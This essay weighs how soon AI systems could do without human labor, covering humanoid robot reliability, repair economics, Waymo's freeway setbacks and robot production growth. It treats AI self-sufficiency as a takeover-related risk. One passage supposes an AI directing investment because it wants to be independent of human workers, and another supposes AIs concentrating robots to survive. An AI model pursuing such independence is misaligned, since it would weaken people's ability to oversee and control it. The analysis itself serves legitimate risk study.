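The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, tends to overheat. Understanding AI reports an analyst's estimate that a year or two ago it could carry a light box for about five minutes before resting for 30 minutes to an hour. By July 2026, operators were getting 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. Over 24 hours, that is 8 to 14 hours of work, at least as long as a technician's shift. For jobs that can wait ten minutes, then, overheating mostly raises the cost. It matters more if the robot has to hold a heavy part in place or crouch, as repair workers often do. Researchers who controlled a humanoid remotely found that its motors overheated after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched.

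Hidden faults may be a bigger problem. After thousands of steps, some robots made by the American company Agility Robotics began to fall over whenever they crouched, but worked normally if they stood up again. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing, so that crouching disconnected a cable and straightening the leg reconnected it.

A large fleet helps developers find rare random faults quickly, because 1,000 robots accumulate 30,000 hours of work in 30 hours. But if a part wears out after 5,000 hours, the failure appears only after about seven months of round-the-clock work, regardless of fleet size. Engineers can speed up wear in a laboratory, though they first have to guess which part will fail. Three rounds of redesign could easily take two years, and better AI would only partly shorten that time.

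Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week. Such a robot would be hopeless commercially if it had to go back to the factory each time. Whether a population of AIs could live with it depends on how much work the repairs take. Let *H* be the hours a robot works between breakdowns, and *r* the hours of robot labor that go into each repair, including the labor of making the spare parts. The share of the fleet's working time that goes into repairs is

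*r* / *H*

Suppose that *H* is 100 hours and a person could do the repair in 5. Robots took four to ten times as long as people on most of Holson's household tasks. At that speed, *r* would be 20 to 50 hours, and the fleet would spend 20% to 50% of its time repairing itself, which is wasteful but sustainable. If *H* were only 40 hours, the slower robots would need more repair labor than they could supply. Adding robots wouldn't help, because each one would create more repair work than it could do.

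### The self-driving comparison

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a robot that worked in demonstrations long before it worked at scale. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's license in four and a half years. The next year, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that most of the company's rides would be in driverless cars within five years. Understanding AI points out that a decade later people still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

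The cars that do exist drive well. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes in an independent study of an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

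Waymo's service is still small despite its safety record. It provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) but operates in only 13 areas of the United States. The company had allowed its cars onto freeways in just five of those areas before it paused all US freeway operations (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

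In November 2026 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones. Regulators had restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and in June the company recalled the software in 3,871 of them, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo began to restore freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three cars entered another closure near San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, but six days later California barred the company from the state's freeways.

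The cars failed in a rare situation after hundreds of millions of miles, and they failed in it again after engineers had tried to fix the problem. A robot that repairs machines would also meet rare situations, such as a pump that someone has half dismantled.

Waymo's record also shows that a machine can be better than people at a task and still need their help. Remote staff help cars that run into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

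The comparison with cars is too pessimistic about robots in some ways. Much of Waymo's delay comes from the need to protect strangers on public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how real-world testing slows such systems, because developers have to wait for failures to learn from and the public may not want to be test subjects. A robot in an empty pump room mainly risks damaging the pump. It can also usually stop to think, which is dangerous on a freeway. Most importantly, the argument about dexterity assumes AGI, which Waymo has never had. An AI with a person's general understanding should know what a row of orange cones means. Binder therefore expects AGI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains.

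In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. Waymo could buy its car bodies from an industry with a century of experience, while robot makers are still working out how to build a durable hand. Waymo's software also has to do only one job, while the robots would have to do thousands.

Lee has a simpler example, in which traffic and difficult software played little part. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance labor and thin profit margins slowed their spread. AGI could take over some of the maintenance, but only once it had robots that could do repairs.

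Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. I think ten years is a reasonable guide for robots developed by people, and the upper end of the range for robots developed with AGI's help.

### How many robots, and how soon

Factories are already making humanoids in growing numbers, but estimates of how many differ. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives one research firm's figures, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest count. The figures in the last column are calculated backward from the growth rates.

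| Who counted | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Growth in a year | Implied figure, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | not given | – |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | almost 300% | about 5,500 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | about 4,700 |
| Chinese application alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | not given | – |
| Chinese "Committee of 100" (China only) | over 40,000 | not given | – |

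Shipments therefore grew four- or fivefold in a year, from a very low base. A shipped robot doesn't necessarily do useful work. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 robots by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes prototyping, mass production and long-term maintenance as separate challenges.

Humanoid robots are already cheap enough that a fast one could soon pay for itself. Binder notes that Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized humanoid. If a $30,000 robot worked 24 hours a day and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A robot that was four to ten times slower than a person would need 24 to 60 weeks. Understanding AI reports that the robot itself has historically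 accounted for well under half the cost of putting it to work, so including the other costs would at least double those times. A robot ten times slower than a person might therefore have to last more than two years to break even.

#### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. It uses two methods:

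- American manufacturing has about twice as much physical capital as the value it produces in a year. If it made nothing but more of the same capital, it would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it could pay for a copy of itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because someone has to build the new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the office work in the robot's cost.

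The second estimate assumes that the robots are fast and durable, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Forethought trusts it less than the first, and expects the early doublings to take "a few years", compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

The time this adds depends heavily on how many robots AI needs. The table assumes a starting stock of 100,000 capable robots.

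| Robots needed | Doublings | At one year each | At two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3 years | 7 years |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 100 million | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 billion | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years |

This gives 10 to 20 years for 100 million robots, the same time Lee expects between a working prototype and robots "all over the place". Lee and Forethought disagree less about manufacturing speed than their conclusions suggest.

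Binder's build-out is faster at the start because it draws on the rest of the economy. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The economy's total output would still take several years to double, since machine tools are scarce and power stations are slow to build. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in two more. Binder's several years include start-up time, whereas Forethought's one year is roughly the pace of an industry that is already running.

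Binder calls a few years of such delay a rounding error, given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That is fair if we want to know the date. But in the date-and-lag model, the delays determine how abruptly dependence ends, and uncertainty about the date has no effect on it.

Steady doubling would make the end of the build-out quite abrupt. If AI needs 100 million robots and the number doubles every year, there would be 12.5 million three years before the finish and 50 million one year before, when people would still be doing half the work. In practice the last stretch would probably be slower, because companies would start with the easiest sites and leave the awkward ones until last.

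#### Whether to trust the trend

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were as capable as human bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee mostly accepted extrapolating for manufacturing, where costs fall fairly predictably as output grows. In the industries Forethought reviews, costs typically halve after production doubles one to five times. If robot costs halved with every three doublings, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000.

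Lee wouldn't extrapolate repairability in the same way. He compared it to Waymo's software, which handled 99% of situations ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. This seems right to me, so we can't infer much from the shipment figures about when robots will be able to maintain themselves.

### Machines that can barely manage

Robots that break down every week would do badly in a market, but AI might not need better ones to do without human labor. The relevant milestone from Cotra's list in Planned Obsolescence is adequacy, when machines can only just manage without people, rather than parity. Human workers could still be better than machines at many jobs at that point, and companies might have good reason to keep employing them.

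Self-sufficiency requires adequacy and slightly more, since the machines have to replace what wears out. Suppose that each robot's labor adds *p* new robots a year, along with the chips, power and factories they need, and that a share *d* of the robots wears out each year. The population grows at the rate

*p* − *d*

If robots last about ten years, *d* is 0.1. With *p* at 0.12, the population grows by 2% a year and takes 35 years to double. Investors would not want such an industry, but it could continue indefinitely without people. If the robots lasted only five years, *d* would be 0.2, and the industry would shrink by 8% a year until it failed. Slow robots can be self-sufficient, but they have to be durable or easy to repair.

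AIs that only had to survive could also shut most of their data centers and concentrate their robots on a few sites. Lee conceded that if AI needed only a thousand robots, it could get by with ones that broke down once a week, but he thinks it would need far more. Even a small AI industry needs a chip factory, which in turn needs suppliers of pumps, chemicals and bearings.

The main difficulty with settling for adequate robots is that someone has to build them. While people are cheaper, companies have little reason to buy millions of bad robots. They might still do so because of, for example, a labor dispute, a war, or an AI in charge of the investment that wanted to be independent of human workers. Otherwise, companies would buy robots in large numbers only when the robots could compete with people on cost, at least in the easier jobs.

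But general-purpose robots can change jobs. If companies had bought ten million of them to pack boxes, AI could send some to repair pumps, if they had the skill. People might still be repairing the pumps because they did it better, so AI would not yet be self-sufficient, but it could become so in the time it took to move the robots. Single-purpose machines can't be reassigned in this way, since a machine that fills bottles can't fix a power station.

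This would also make the change hard to see coming. Cotra points out that nobody will bother to hand AI research over to AIs when they can barely manage it, so we may not notice when they reach that point. Likewise, a chip factory's owners would be unlikely to send the technicians home just to find out whether the machines could keep it running, even badly, without them.

### One task in 20

People would probably be busier during the build-out than before it. Binder expects that more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Forethought describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones, and guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate assumes that each worker's productivity doubles, firms' productivity triples and the number of manual workers doubles.

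These workers act as a buffer, doing whatever the robots can't do yet and repairing the robots. Binder's point that output could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20 depends on them. Suppose an industry has 100 workers who divide their time evenly among 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of the tasks. At the old level of output, the remaining task needs only five workers, but once output has grown 20-fold, it needs all 100. If they all left, output would fall to zero, just as it would have before the machines took over any tasks.

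The buffer may even prolong dependence on human labor. As long as 95 spare workers are looking for jobs, labor for the last task is cheap, and nobody gains much by automating it. The incentive to automate grows only as output approaches the limit, which is a reason to doubt Binder's expectation that engineers will have automated the last tasks by then.

The smallest number of people who could keep the AIs going does fall, from 100 to 5 in the example. If today's AIs need 20 million people, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions, automating 19 out of 20 tasks would reduce that number to a million. To reduce it to 1,000, few enough to worry Cotra, machines would have to take over all but one part in 20,000 of the work. These figures leave out the need to have someone on call at every distant site.

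### What would change their minds

Near the end of their debate, Cotra and Lee said what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like one graph of how good robot hands are and another of how fast factories are making humanoids. She would also ask why the hands are bad. If a company could build a great hand for $100 million, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with experience. If nobody knew how to build one at any price, she would expect a longer wait. She would also expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot learning stagnated.

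As an early warning, Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and especially what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought mostly specialized machines, he would conclude that people were going to keep an essential role. If companies were increasingly able to use humanoids in human jobs, he could imagine the share of work they do reaching 100% after a decade or so. A rapid increase in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

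By that last measure, the evidence from 2026 is somewhat against him, since shipments have risen at least fourfold in a year. The shipment figures would be stronger evidence if makers also published how many hours their robots work between repairs, and who repairs them.

Cotra cares less than Lee about the shape of the robots. She would like someone to map all of AI production, starting with how much TSMC (the largest maker of advanced chips) and the power companies have already automated. The map would show how many people AI production still requires, and she would track that number over time. The trend would distinguish a gradual end from an abrupt one fairly well. The number would take about 44 years to fall from 20 million to 1,000 if it dropped by a fifth each year, and about 14 years if it halved each year.

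The count would be hard to do properly. Payroll records include many people AI could do without, and give almost no weight to a technician whom a mine calls once a year. Whoever made the map would have to find out how long the machines at each site would keep running if nobody came.
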